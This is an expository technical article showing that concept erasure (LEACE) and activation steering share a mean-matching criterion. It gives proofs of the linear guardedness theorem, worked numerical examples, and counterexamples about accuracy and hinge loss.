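# Mean-Matching as a Shared Criterion for Concept Erasure and Activation Steering

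## Hidden vectors, class means and the two kinds of edit

Concept erasure and activation steering are two ways of editing the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Erasure removes a property, such as the gender of the person a text describes, so that later steps of the computation cannot use it. Steering pushes the vectors towards one value of a property, such as "not toxic", to change the output. Researchers developed the two techniques largely separately, but the simplest versions of both meet the same condition: after the edit, groups of inputs that differ in the property have the same average vector.

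A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the next layer takes these vectors as input. Each vector is called a representation. It has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,600 in the largest. To represent a whole document, researchers often use the vector at the last token, since by then the model has processed everything before it. One can picture a representation as a point in a space with one axis per number.

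*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" broadly, for any feature that people understand, from a behaviour to a personality trait. In mean-matching, a concept is more narrowly a label on each input. The labels sort the inputs into classes, and the average of the representations in a class is its class mean. With two classes, the mean difference δ is the mean of class 1 minus the mean of class 0. If the inputs are biographies labelled by gender, δ points from the class mean for male biographies to the class mean for female ones, or the reverse, depending on which class is numbered 1.

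An edit built on class labels can only equalise the groups that those labels define. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. This gave them two classes and, as they acknowledge, left out anyone who does not fit a binary classification.

### What each edit is for

Hiring is a natural use for erasure, because an employer who screens applicants with software wants the score to depend on their skills and not on their gender. Deleting names and pronouns from the text can leave other cues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to an orchestra audition where a curtain hides the candidate but not the sound of the candidate's shoes. They tested the deletion on a related task, predicting which of 28 occupations a biography belongs to. For each occupation, they subtracted the share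 of men whom the classifier placed correctly from the same share for women. With names and pronouns in the text, this gap rose with the percentage of women in the occupation, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier they trained. Deleting the names and pronouns shrank the gaps, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

Instructions are also fragile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés along with prompts warning against discrimination. The prompts worked in bare test scenarios, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The models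 also inferred race from a college affiliation.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the representations by finding the direction along which the group means differ and moving every candidate's position along it to the midpoint between the two groups. This typically reduced the bias to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. The midpoint suits this application, which calls for erasure because the employer has no preferred gender to steer towards and only wants gender to stop affecting the outcome.

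Researchers also use erasure to study how models work. If a model gets worse at a task after a concept is removed, that is evidence that it relied on the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) to measure how much language models depend on it when they predict text. Such a test needs an edit that does little other damage, because any other damage would inflate the estimate. This is one reason researchers care so much about making the smallest change that removes the concept.

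Toxicity is different because the developer wants one particular value. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, argue that erasure is a poor fit for it. If an edit makes the representations of toxic and harmless text indistinguishable, the model may lose the ability to tell the two apart, which it needs to produce only harmless text. It could even produce toxic text more often than before. The developer needs an edit that moves toxic representations to the harmless side and leaves the harmless ones where they are.

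This argument describes what could happen, and the main toxicity comparison in the same paper does not include an eraser that would show whether it does. There is also evidence that deletion can push behaviour one way. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whom Karvonen and Marks cite, stopped models from refusing requests by deleting a single direction from their activations. The effect of deleting a direction therefore probably depends a good deal on whether the model uses it to recognise a thing or to produce it. The argument still establishes the weaker claim that making two classes indistinguishable does not by itself determine which class the output will resemble, and that is enough for present purposes.

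The concept alone does not determine which edit to use. Singh and colleagues also applied steering to gender, moving the representations of male biographies onto those of female ones before training an occupation classifier. This reduced the difference between the groups that the classifier could use, which is also the goal of erasure.

### Two literatures and where they met

Work on erasure began with word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 built a "gender direction" from differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and removed the component along it from other words' vectors. This method relied on a person choosing the right word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept, deleted the direction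 it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until a new classifier could do no better than chance. Each deletion is a projection that removes all variation along one direction, so many rounds remove many directions, some of which may carry other information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, showed that a single projection along the difference of the class means was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds in the gender experiments they repeated.

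Steering also has earlier precedents. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, cite image generators in which adding a certain vector produced smiles, and analogies made by adding and subtracting word vectors. In language models, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, searched for a vector they could add to GPT-2's hidden states to make it output a chosen sentence. They then averaged such vectors over 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences and used the difference between the averages to flip the sentiment of other sentences. Instead of searching for a vector, Turner and colleagues ran the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed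 new text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make a model's answers more truthful. One of the directions they tried ran from the mean activation for false answers to the mean for true ones.

By then both groups were computing δ, one to delete it and the other to add it, but neither had a theoretical reason why the mean should be the statistic that matters. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues gave one for erasure by proving that a concept is hidden from every linear predictor exactly when the class means are equal. They also derived LEACE, the least-change edit that makes the means equal. In 2024, Singh and colleagues applied the same condition to steering. They showed that the least-change map that equalises the means while changing only one class is to add the mean difference, which practitioners had already been doing without a theoretical justification.

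More recent work studies the two edits together. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that the usual way of deleting a steering direction is a special case of LEACE, valid when the representations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a network whose first half removes the concept from a representation and whose second half rebuilds the representation with whatever value of the concept the user supplies.

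### An example in the plane

Real representations have many dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows nearly everything that matters. In this example, points in the plane belong to one of two equally likely classes. Class 0 has mean (0,0) and class 1 has mean (2,0), so δ = (2,0) and the overall mean is (1,0). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, x₁, and not in the second, x₂.

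The points also scatter around their means. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their distances from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together. A covariance matrix collects these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal. In the example, both classes have the within-class covariance

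[[1, 1], [1, 2]].

So x₁ has variance 1 around its class mean, x₂ has variance 2, and the covariance of 1 means that a point lying to the right of its class mean tends to lie above it as well. (Real classes rarely share one covariance matrix. The example assumes it to keep the arithmetic short.)

Someone who ignores the labels and measures the scatter of all the points around (1,0) gets a different matrix. To see how it arises, split each point's distance from the overall mean into two steps, from the overall mean to the class mean and from the class mean to the point. When one multiplies out the products and averages them, the mixed terms vanish, because the second step averages to zero within each class. What remains is the within-class covariance plus the scatter of the class means themselves. Each class mean lies half of δ away from the overall mean, on one side or the other, so the scatter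 of the means is (δ/2)(δ/2)ᵀ, or one quarter of δδᵀ. (The product δδᵀ is the matrix of all products of δ's entries.) Here that gives

[[1, 1], [1, 2]] + ¼ [[4, 0], [0, 0]] = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The separation of the classes doubles the variance of x₁ and changes nothing else. If class 1 made up a fraction p of the data instead of half, the quarter would become p(1 − p).

Cross-covariance measures how the coordinates vary with the label rather than with each other. Each point has a label z, which is 0 or 1 according to its class. On average, points in class 1 are 1 above the overall mean of x₁, and their label is ½ above the mean label. Points in class 0 are below both means by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is ½ for each class, so the covariance of x₁ with z is ½. The covariance of x₂ with z is 0, so the cross-covariance is (½, 0), a quarter of δ. Belrose and colleagues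 use a separate 0-or-1 label for each class so that the method extends to more than two classes. Their cross-covariance matrix therefore has one column per class, here (−½, 0) for class 0 and (½, 0) for class 1.

Most of the edits will be affine maps, which multiply a vector by a fixed matrix and then add a fixed vector. For example, a crude eraser replaces every point (x₁, x₂) with (1, x₂), which puts both class means at (1,0). A simple steering edit adds (2,0) only to the points of class 0, which puts both class means at (2,0). Both edits make the class means equal, but the steering edit requires knowing which class a point belongs to.

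A linear predictor predicts the label from a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A loss function scores each guess, with higher scores for worse guesses. The loss is convex if the loss of an average of guesses is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is one example. When the true label is 1, guesses of 0 and 1 have an average loss of ½, while their average, ½, has a loss of ¼.

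Without looking at the points at all, the best guess under squared error is ½ every time, at an expected loss of ¼. The best linear predictor that uses only x₁ is ¼ + x₁/4, and it halves the loss to ⅛. The best one that uses both coordinates is

⅙ + x₁/3 − x₂/6,

with an expected loss of 1/12. It is perhaps surprising that x₂ helps, since the classes have the same mean there. It helps because part of the scatter in x₁ also shows up in x₂, and subtracting some of x₂ cancels it, so that the difference between the classes stands out more clearly. To hide the concept from linear predictors, an edit has to raise that 1/12 all the way back to ¼, and has to do the equivalent for every other convex loss, a state known as linear guardedness.

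## Why equal class means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness

Checking linear guardedness directly would require trying every linear predictor under every convex loss. The theorem in *LEACE* shows that comparing the class means is enough. Its proof is short in both directions, but it depends on the words "convex" and "every", and informal restatements of the result tend to omit one or the other.

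### What guardedness means

Let X be the representation of a randomly chosen input. Its label Z has k entries, one per class, where Zⱼ is 1 if the input belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. Let pⱼ be the probability of class j, μⱼ the mean of X within that class, and μ the overall mean of X. We assume only that every class has positive probability and that X has a finite mean, so the classes can have any shape and need not share a covariance matrix.

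With k classes, a linear predictor produces one score for each, η(x) = b + Wx, where b is a vector of constants and W a matrix of weights. Write L(η, z) for the loss of these scores when the true label is z, and assume that it is never negative. If W is zero, the predictor ignores the representation and its scores are always b. The lowest expected loss that such a constant guess can reach is

L₀ = min over b of E[L(b, Z)],

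where E stands for the average over inputs. (Strictly, L₀ may be a limit that constant guesses approach without reaching.) Belrose and colleagues call it the trivially attainable loss. In the two-dimensional example it was ¼ under squared error.

The definition of guardedness applies to any family of predictors that includes the constant ones. X guards Z if no other representation is worse for predicting Z, meaning that none gives the family a higher minimum expected loss under any loss function in a given set. Linear guardedness is the case where the family consists of all linear predictors and the set contains every non-negative convex loss.

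This is equivalent to the simpler description in terms of constant guesses. A constant guess is available on every representation, so no representation has a lowest loss above L₀. A representation that is zero for every input has a lowest loss of exactly L₀, because any predictor gives the same guess for all inputs. L₀ is therefore the largest value the lowest loss can take, and X guards Z exactly when no predictor on X has a loss below L₀. This argument uses neither linearity nor convexity.

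### The theorem

According to the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent. If one holds, they all do.

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
3. The class means are all equal, and so each equals the overall mean μ.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every entry of Z.
5. Every linear predictor has statistical parity, meaning that its average score is the same in every class.

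We can't test every predictor and loss in the second condition, but the theorem lets us check that condition using class means and covariances. These are easy to compute from a labelled dataset, and an edit can be designed to change them.

The class means are equal exactly when every linear predictor satisfies statistical parity, meaning that its average score is the same in every class. The average score of a linear predictor in class j is b + Wμⱼ, so if the means are equal, the average scores are too. Conversely, each coordinate of x is itself a linear predictor, so if every linear predictor has the same average score in every class, the class means are equal.

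Statistical parity in this sense concerns average scores. But an employer who interviews everyone above a cut-off will care about the share of each group above it, and two groups with the same average score can have very different shares above it.

### Equal means are enough

The proof of sufficiency uses Jensen's inequality, which extends the defining property of a convex loss to any probability distribution over guesses.

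Suppose that all the class means equal μ, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss.

First split the expected loss by class. It is the sum, over the classes, of pⱼ times the average loss within class j.

Within class j, the label is fixed and only the scores vary, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average scores.

Because the predictor is linear, its average scores in class j are the scores it gives to the average point, b + Wμⱼ.

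Because the class means are equal, the average scores b + Wμⱼ equal b + Wμ for every class j.

So the expected loss is at least the sum over j of pⱼ L(b + Wμ, j). This sum is the expected loss of always guessing b + Wμ, and no constant guess has an expected loss below L₀. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least L₀.

The argument is that replacing each point with the mean of its class cannot increase the predictor's error. In the two-dimensional example, the class means are (0,0) and (2,0). Given only those two points, a predictor can use x₁/2 and make no errors, so before an edit the lower bound on its error is zero and gives no protection. After an edit moves both means to (1,0), the predictor has only one input point, and its squared error is at least ¼.

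The third step depends on linearity. If a predictor used the square of a coordinate, its average score on a class would also depend on the class's variance, which can differ between classes with equal means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends both halves of the proof to polynomial predictors, for which the higher moments of the classes must also match. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors in general, classifiers stacked on the outputs of other classifiers, or predictors applied only to a subgroup of the inputs.

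### Equal means are necessary

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the constant guess under any convex loss. This must hold for cross-entropy in particular, the loss that logistic regression and most neural classifiers minimise. Cross-entropy first turns the scores into probabilities,

qᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + … + exp(ηₖ)),

and the loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability for the true class. Its slope has a very simple form. If the score ηᵢ rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate qᵢ − Zᵢ. Raising the score of the true class lowers the loss, and raising the score of any other class increases it.

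Setting W = 0 and bᵢ = log pᵢ gives the best constant prediction, which assigns each class its actual frequency, qᵢ = pᵢ. By assumption no linear predictor does better, so these values minimize the expected loss, and the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero there.

Let wᵢ be the weights that produce the score for class i. The score is bᵢ + wᵢ·x, so changing wᵢ changes the loss at the rate (qᵢ − Zᵢ)x. Averaged over all inputs, with qᵢ = pᵢ, the slope is

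E[(pᵢ − Zᵢ)X] = pᵢμ − pᵢμᵢ = pᵢ(μ − μᵢ).

The second term comes out as it does because ZᵢX equals X for inputs in class i and zero for all the others. Since pᵢ is positive, the slope vanishes only if μᵢ = μ. The same goes for each class, so all the class means are equal. (Averaging the slopes is legitimate because pᵢ − Zᵢ always lies between −1 and 1 and X has a finite mean.)

When the means differ, the calculation also shows how to change the predictor to reduce the loss. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the class 1 weights is ½[(1, 0) − (2, 0)] = (−½, 0), so putting a small positive weight on x₁ lowers the loss. In general, a small step along the difference between the means gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

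Belrose and colleagues prove that equal class means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness under a wider family of losses, which includes cross-entropy. Each loss in this family must have bounded slopes, and its slope with respect to a wrong class's score must never be zero or depend on which other class is the true one.

The two halves of the proof show that testing with cross-entropy is enough. If no linear predictor beats the constant guess under cross-entropy, the class means are equal, and if the means are equal, no linear predictor beats the constant guess under any convex loss. Checking an edit with logistic regression therefore covers all the other convex losses too, at least when the regression reaches its true minimum. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) relies on this when it measures leakage with a linear probe,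 a linear predictor trained to detect a concept. It describes the criterion as broader than any particular choice of logistic regression, but warns that the edited representation can still depend on the concept.

### Cross-covariance and the mean difference

Erasers and steering vectors look different on paper partly because the literature on erasure usually works with the cross-covariance matrix and the literature on steering with the mean difference. The two contain the same information. For class j, the definition of covariance gives

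Cov(X, Zⱼ) = E[XZⱼ] − E[X]E[Zⱼ] = pⱼμⱼ − pⱼμ = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

This is the slope from the previous proof with its sign reversed. It is zero exactly when the mean of class j equals the overall mean, so the cross-covariance is zero if and only if all the class means are equal.

The research group EleutherAI, in a blog post about a variant of LEACE, goes one step further and compares each class with the rest of the data. Let δⱼ be the mean of class j minus the mean of all inputs outside it. The overall mean is pⱼ times the first plus 1 − pⱼ times the second, so μⱼ − μ equals (1 − pⱼ)δⱼ. Putting this into the formula gives

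Cov(X, Zⱼ) = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)δⱼ = Var(Zⱼ)δⱼ,

since pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is the variance of a label that is 1 with probability pⱼ and 0 otherwise. Column j of the cross-covariance matrix is thus the mean difference for class j, scaled by the variance of its label. With two equally common classes the variance is ¼, which is why the cross-covariance in the two-dimensional example came out as a quarter of δ.

With more classes the columns point in different directions, but they always add up to zero because the entries of Z add up to 1. For example, if three classes have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ and means 0, 4 and 8 in a single coordinate, the overall mean is 3 and the covariances are −1.5, 0.25 and 1.25, which sum to zero. An edit therefore has to deal with at most k − 1 independent directions for k classes, and with just one for two classes, the direction of δ.

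The cross-covariance is exactly zero when the class means are equal, and vice versa, but a small cross-covariance can occur with a large difference in means if a class is rare. For example, a class that makes up 1% of the data has a label variance of about 0.0099, so a mean difference of 10 produces a covariance of only 0.099.

### Why the loss has to be convex

EleutherAI describes the goal of erasure as a representation from which "no linear classifier can do better than chance". This description is false if "better than chance" refers to accuracy, which is how most people would read it.

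Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single number. Class 0 is always at 0. Class 1 is at −1 with probability 0.9 and at 9 with probability 0.1, so its mean is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0. The class means are equal, so the concept is linearly guarded. But a rule that guesses class 1 whenever the number is below −0.5, and class 0 otherwise, is right for all of class 0 and 90% of class 1, which gives it an overall accuracy of 95%.

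The theorem does not cover accuracy because the corresponding loss, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, is not convex. The rule guesses class 1 when the score −0.5 − x is positive. The members of class 1 at −1 score 0.5, and the few at 9 score −9.5. Their average score is −0.5, which would be a wrong answer with a loss of 1, but the average loss in the class is only 0.1. Replacing the points by their mean therefore makes the predictor look much worse than it is. Jensen's inequality rules this out for convex losses.

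The result for the same score is quite different under cross-entropy. If the score is read as the log-odds of class 1, the expected loss is 0.925, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess of even odds. Only one input in twenty is at 9, but the confident mistakes there have a loss of about 9.5 each, which is enough to cancel the gains everywhere else.

The effect grows as the tail becomes rarer and longer. If class 1 is at −1 with probability 0.99 and at 99 with probability 0.01, the means are still equal and the rule is right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100% but can't reach it, because a threshold that separated the classes completely would have their mean scores on opposite sides. The problem also occurs without a long tail. If class 0 is always at 0 and class 1 is equally likely to be at −1 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 is right 75% of the time. No threshold can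 do better than 75% when the two classes are equally common and each is symmetric around the shared mean.

In the original example, an employer who interviewed everyone with a number below −0.5 would interview 90% of class 1 and none of class 0. The average number is the same in both groups, so statistical parity holds in the theorem's sense even though the decisions are almost as unequal as possible.

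A similar warning applies to AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks inputs. It is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the class means are equal. In the example, a random member of class 1 has a higher −x than a random member of class 0 nine times out of ten, so the AUROC is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for chance.

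He and colleagues add that fitting a probe in the usual way will not produce such a score. If the loss is strictly convex, as the logistic loss is, Jensen's inequality is strict unless the score is constant within each class. With equal means, that constant must be the same for both classes. The fully trained probe therefore gives every input the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The usual check on an eraser, that a logistic probe performs at chance, confirms that the means are equal but does not show that a carefully chosen threshold would be at chance too.

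The guarantee is also limited by sampling. In practice, the class means come from a sample, and an edit can make them equal only on that sample. On new inputs they will differ slightly, so the guarantee holds approximately at best. A probe's AUROC of 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser follows arithmetically from the equal means, so it is not evidence that the erasure holds on new data.

### Why it has to be every convex loss

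The proof of necessity started from cross-entropy, and it does not work for every convex loss taken alone. A trivial counterexample is a loss that is zero for every prediction, which is convex and makes a constant prediction optimal for any representation. Hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, is a more serious one.

Hinge loss uses a single score s, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. For a member of class 1 the loss is 1 − s, or zero once s reaches 1. For a member of class 0 it is 1 + s, or zero once s is down to −1. Suppose that class 0 makes up 90% of the data and is equally likely to be at −1 or 1, and that class 1 makes up the other 10% and is at −1 with probability 0.75 and at 1 with probability 0.25. The means are 0 and −0.5. These are the shares of all inputs at each position:

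| | x = −1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Class 1 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

There are only two positions, so a linear score can take any pair of values on them, and one can choose the best score for each position separately. At x = −1, a score between −1 and 1 contributes

0.45(1 + s) + 0.075(1 − s) = 0.525 + 0.375s

to the expected loss. This increases with s, so the best choice in the range is −1. Scores below −1 are worse, because the loss for class 0 is already zero and the loss for class 1 keeps growing. At x = 1 the contribution is 0.475 + 0.425s, and the best choice is again −1. The best linear predictor therefore scores everything at −1, for a total loss of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. That is a constant guess, and it is optimal even though the means differ.

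The calculation behind the necessity proof breaks down because the loss for class 0 has a corner at a score of −1, where the best guess lies, so there is no slope to set to zero. As soon as the score rises above −1, the loss for class 0 increases at its full rate. Since class 0 is the majority at both positions, raising the score at either one increases the expected loss, even though class 1 is somewhat likelier at position −1 than at the other.

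Under cross-entropy, a predictor can reduce its loss by using the input. Class 1 makes up one in seven of the inputs at −1 and one in nineteen of those at 1. A predictor that outputs these frequencies has an expected loss of 0.313, compared with 0.325 for a constant guess of 10%. The improvement is small, but the theorem requires that there be none.

As with hinge loss, the best rule for accuracy here is to guess class 0 every time, which is right 90% of the time. Accuracy can therefore mislead in both directions. A linear rule was right 95% of the time in the earlier example even though the means were equal, and here no rule beats the majority guess even though the means differ. The second failure is perhaps more likely in practice, since concepts such as toxicity are often rare in a dataset. A probe that only matches the majority guess is weak evidence that an eraser has worked, so the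 researcher should check the probe's cross-entropy or simply compare the means.

Singh and colleagues define guardedness with respect to "a convex loss function" and then restate the theorem in those terms. Read literally, the restatement covers an arbitrary single loss rather than all of them, and is false, as the hinge example shows. This does not affect their steering results, which start from the requirement that the means be equal and do not use the loss.

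### The earlier definition, from usable information

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defined guardedness before the theorem about means existed. Its definition uses a measure of usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about Y from X. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can decipher them. They propose V-information, which limits the observer to a chosen family of predictors, V. It is the lowest cross-entropy loss the family can reach when predicting Y without X, minus the lowest it can reach with X. Computation such as deciphering a message can increase V-information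 but not mutual information.

Ravfogel and colleagues say an edit guards a concept to within ε if the remaining V-information is less than ε. For cross-entropy, the lowest loss without X is the trivially attainable loss L₀. Guardedness under cross-entropy alone, in the sense of *LEACE*, is therefore equivalent to zero V-information, or to guardedness to within every positive ε. For linear predictors, by the theorem, zero V-information is also equivalent to equal class means, and so to guardedness under all convex losses.

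The two definitions agree when ε is zero, but the earlier one also measures how much information about the concept remains. This is useful on new data, where the class means are never exactly equal, so the all-or-nothing definition is not met. But someone has to choose ε, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave open how closely a value measured on a finite sample bounds the true one.

They also recognised that low V-information need not mean low accuracy. Their example is a model that always gives the correct label a probability just above ½, so it is never wrong, yet its cross-entropy is almost that of a blind guess. The example does not quite prove the point, because V-information depends on the best predictor in the family. If the weights can be any size, the family also contains the same model with its weights multiplied by a thousand, which has a loss close to zero. The example therefore needs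 some limit on the size of the weights. The skewed example above supports the same conclusion without a limit, since its V-information is exactly zero and a linear rule is right 95% of the time.

To address the gap, Ravfogel and colleagues propose a second definition, which requires the best accuracy achievable from the representation to exceed that of a constant guess by less than ε. They prove that, for two equally common classes, this limits differences in decisions as well as in average scores. If a linear classifier makes yes-or-no decisions from the edited representation, the fraction of yes decisions differs between the classes by at most 2ε. In the skewed example, the excess accuracy is 0.45 and the fractions differ by 0.9, exactly the limit.

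People concerned with hiring decisions might prefer this definition, but it is much harder to satisfy. With two equally common classes, an ε of zero would require the same share of each class to exceed every threshold on every weighted sum of the coordinates. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, this happens only if the two classes have identical distributions. An edit that achieved this would hide the concept from every predictor, linear or not. Linear guardedness requires only equal class means, which an affine map can produce, because its definition is restricted to convex losses.

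### Concepts that are quantities

Some concepts are numerical, such as a person's age or the sentiment of a review on a scale from very negative to very positive. Z can then take any value, and there may be no class means to match, but Belrose and colleagues note that part of the theorem still holds if squared error is the only loss. In that case, the constant guess is optimal among linear predictors exactly when the cross-covariance between X and Z is zero.

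The reason is the standard formula for linear regression, in which the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix of X times the cross-covariance. In the two-dimensional example that product is

⅓ [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] (½, 0) = (⅓, −⅙),

which are the weights of the best predictor from the previous section. If the cross-covariance is zero, so are the weights, and the prediction is constant.

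The link with usable information also holds for squared error. Xu and colleagues show that if the predictors are bell curves of fixed width, centred on a linear function of X, then V-information equals the variance of Z times R², the fraction of that variance that a linear regression explains. In the example, R² is ⅔ and the variance of the label is ¼, so the V-information is ⅙. The best linear predictor lowered the squared error by the same amount, from ¼ to 1/12.

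Zero covariance no longer guarantees linear guardedness under convex losses other than squared error. Suppose that Z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the representation is a single number equal to Z². Their covariance is zero, because the cases with Z = −1 cancel those with Z = 1, so no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under squared error. Now suppose the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a guess is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high, the usual convex loss for estimating a 90th percentile. The best constant guess is 1, with an expected loss of 0.1. Guessing the value of the representation itself, a linear prediction, lowers the expected loss to about 0.067.

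Which version of the theorem applies depends on how the concept is coded. A researcher who numbers three age bands −1, 0 and 1 gets only the guarantee for squared error, and in this example would conclude that there was nothing to erase. With a separate 0-or-1 entry for each band, the class means are 1, 0 and 1, which are unequal, so the concept is not linearly guarded. An eraser fitted to those labels would have to change the representation.

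## Concept erasure: moving every class to a common mean

To hide a concept from linear predictors, an edit has to give every class the same mean. Take an affine edit r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a vector. It moves the mean of class j to Pμⱼ + b, so with two classes the new means differ by

(Pμ₁ + b) − (Pμ₀ + b) = Pδ.

The map therefore erases the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. The vector b does not affect this condition because it moves both classes by the same amount.

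With more classes, the condition involves the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, whose columns point from the overall mean towards each class mean. The edit changes the cross-covariance to PΣ_XZ, which the theorem in *LEACE* requires to be zero. The kernel of P, which is the set of vectors that P sends to zero, must therefore contain every column of Σ_XZ.

Many matrices P satisfy Pδ = 0. With two classes and 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, P has 589,824 entries, and the condition gives only 768 equations for them. One solution sends every representation to zero, but as Singh and colleagues point out, this hides every other concept as well. Researchers therefore look for the erasing map that changes the representations least. Belrose and colleagues measure the change by E‖r(X) − X‖², the average squared distance that a point moves.

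### Deriving LEACE

The best b is μ − Pμ. The average squared distance is the squared length of the average displacement plus the variance of the displacements around that average. Only the first term depends on b, and this choice makes it zero. The least-change map therefore leaves the overall mean unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, δ = (2,0), so Pδ = 0 means that the first column of P is zero. The edited point can depend on x₂ but not on x₁. Since the overall mean (1,0) stays in place, every remaining candidate has the form

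(x₁, x₂) → (1 + a·x₂, c·x₂).

Each output coordinate is now a separate least-squares problem. Setting c = 1 leaves x₂ unchanged. For the other coordinate, the best a is the slope of the regression of x₁ on x₂, which is their covariance divided by the variance of x₂, or ½. The least-change map therefore sends (x₁, x₂) to (1 + x₂/2, x₂). Its mean squared change is the residual variance of x₁ after regression on x₂, 2 − ½ = 1.5. The crude eraser that replaces x₁ with 1 has a mean squared change of 2, the full variance of x₁.

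LEACE does the same in any number of dimensions. It replaces each coordinate with its best approximation among the weighted sums that have zero covariance with the concept. The approximation is awkward to compute directly because the coordinates are usually correlated with one another, so LEACE first switches to uncorrelated coordinates.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and Σ^½ its square root, the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The whitening matrix is W = (Σ^½)⁺, where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. LEACE then takes three steps:

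1. Whiten: compute y = W(x − μ). The coordinates of y have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
2. Project: remove from y its component in the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_XZ, the cross-covariance of y with the concept.
3. Unwhiten: multiply the result by W⁺ and add μ back.

To see why this gives the smallest change, assume that Σ has an inverse. Any affine map that preserves the overall mean can be written as μ + Ay for some matrix A, and leaving x alone corresponds to A = W⁺. Because the coordinates of y are uncorrelated with variance 1, the mean squared change is simply the sum of the squared entries of A − W⁺. Erasure requires every row of A to be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ. The nearest such row to a given row of W⁺ is its orthogonal projection, and the second step carries out that projection for all the rows at once. Putting the steps together gives

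r(x) = x − W⁺(WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺W(x − μ).

The same map minimises the mean squared change in every norm that comes from an inner product, because changing the norm only reweights least-squares problems that LEACE already solves separately. The derivation does not require Z to consist of class labels, so the formula also applies to numerical concepts, though only with the weaker guarantee for squared error.

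With two classes, all the columns of Σ_XZ are multiples of δ. If Σ has an inverse, the matrix in the formula simplifies to

P = I − δδᵀΣ⁻¹ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Multiplying by δ gives δ − δ = 0, as required. In the example, P has rows (0, ½) and (0, 1), which is the map found above.

When Singh and colleagues restate the result, they write the whitening matrix as Σ^½, as they explain in a footnote. A reader who missed the footnote and used the ordinary square root would get (1 − x₂/2, x₂) in the example. That map still erases the concept, but it tilts the wrong way and has a loss of 3.5, which is higher than the crude eraser's.

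LEACE takes little compute and memory. A program can accumulate the means and covariances as the data streams in, without storing the representations. The result is an affine map, so a developer can often merge it into the model's weight matrices, as Gaintseva and colleagues note, and then it adds nothing to the running time.

### Why the projection is oblique

LEACE is a projection, meaning that applying it a second time has no further effect. It is usually not an orthogonal projection, the kind that moves each point perpendicularly onto a line or plane. Earlier work on erasure assumed orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point on that line or plane.

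However, the erasure condition does not determine which plane the points land on. With two classes, Pδ = 0 means that points move parallel to δ, which is horizontal in the example. The orthogonal projection moves them onto the vertical line x₁ = 1. LEACE moves them onto the slanted line x₁ = 1 + x₂/2, which follows the tilt of the data, so they move a shorter distance on average.

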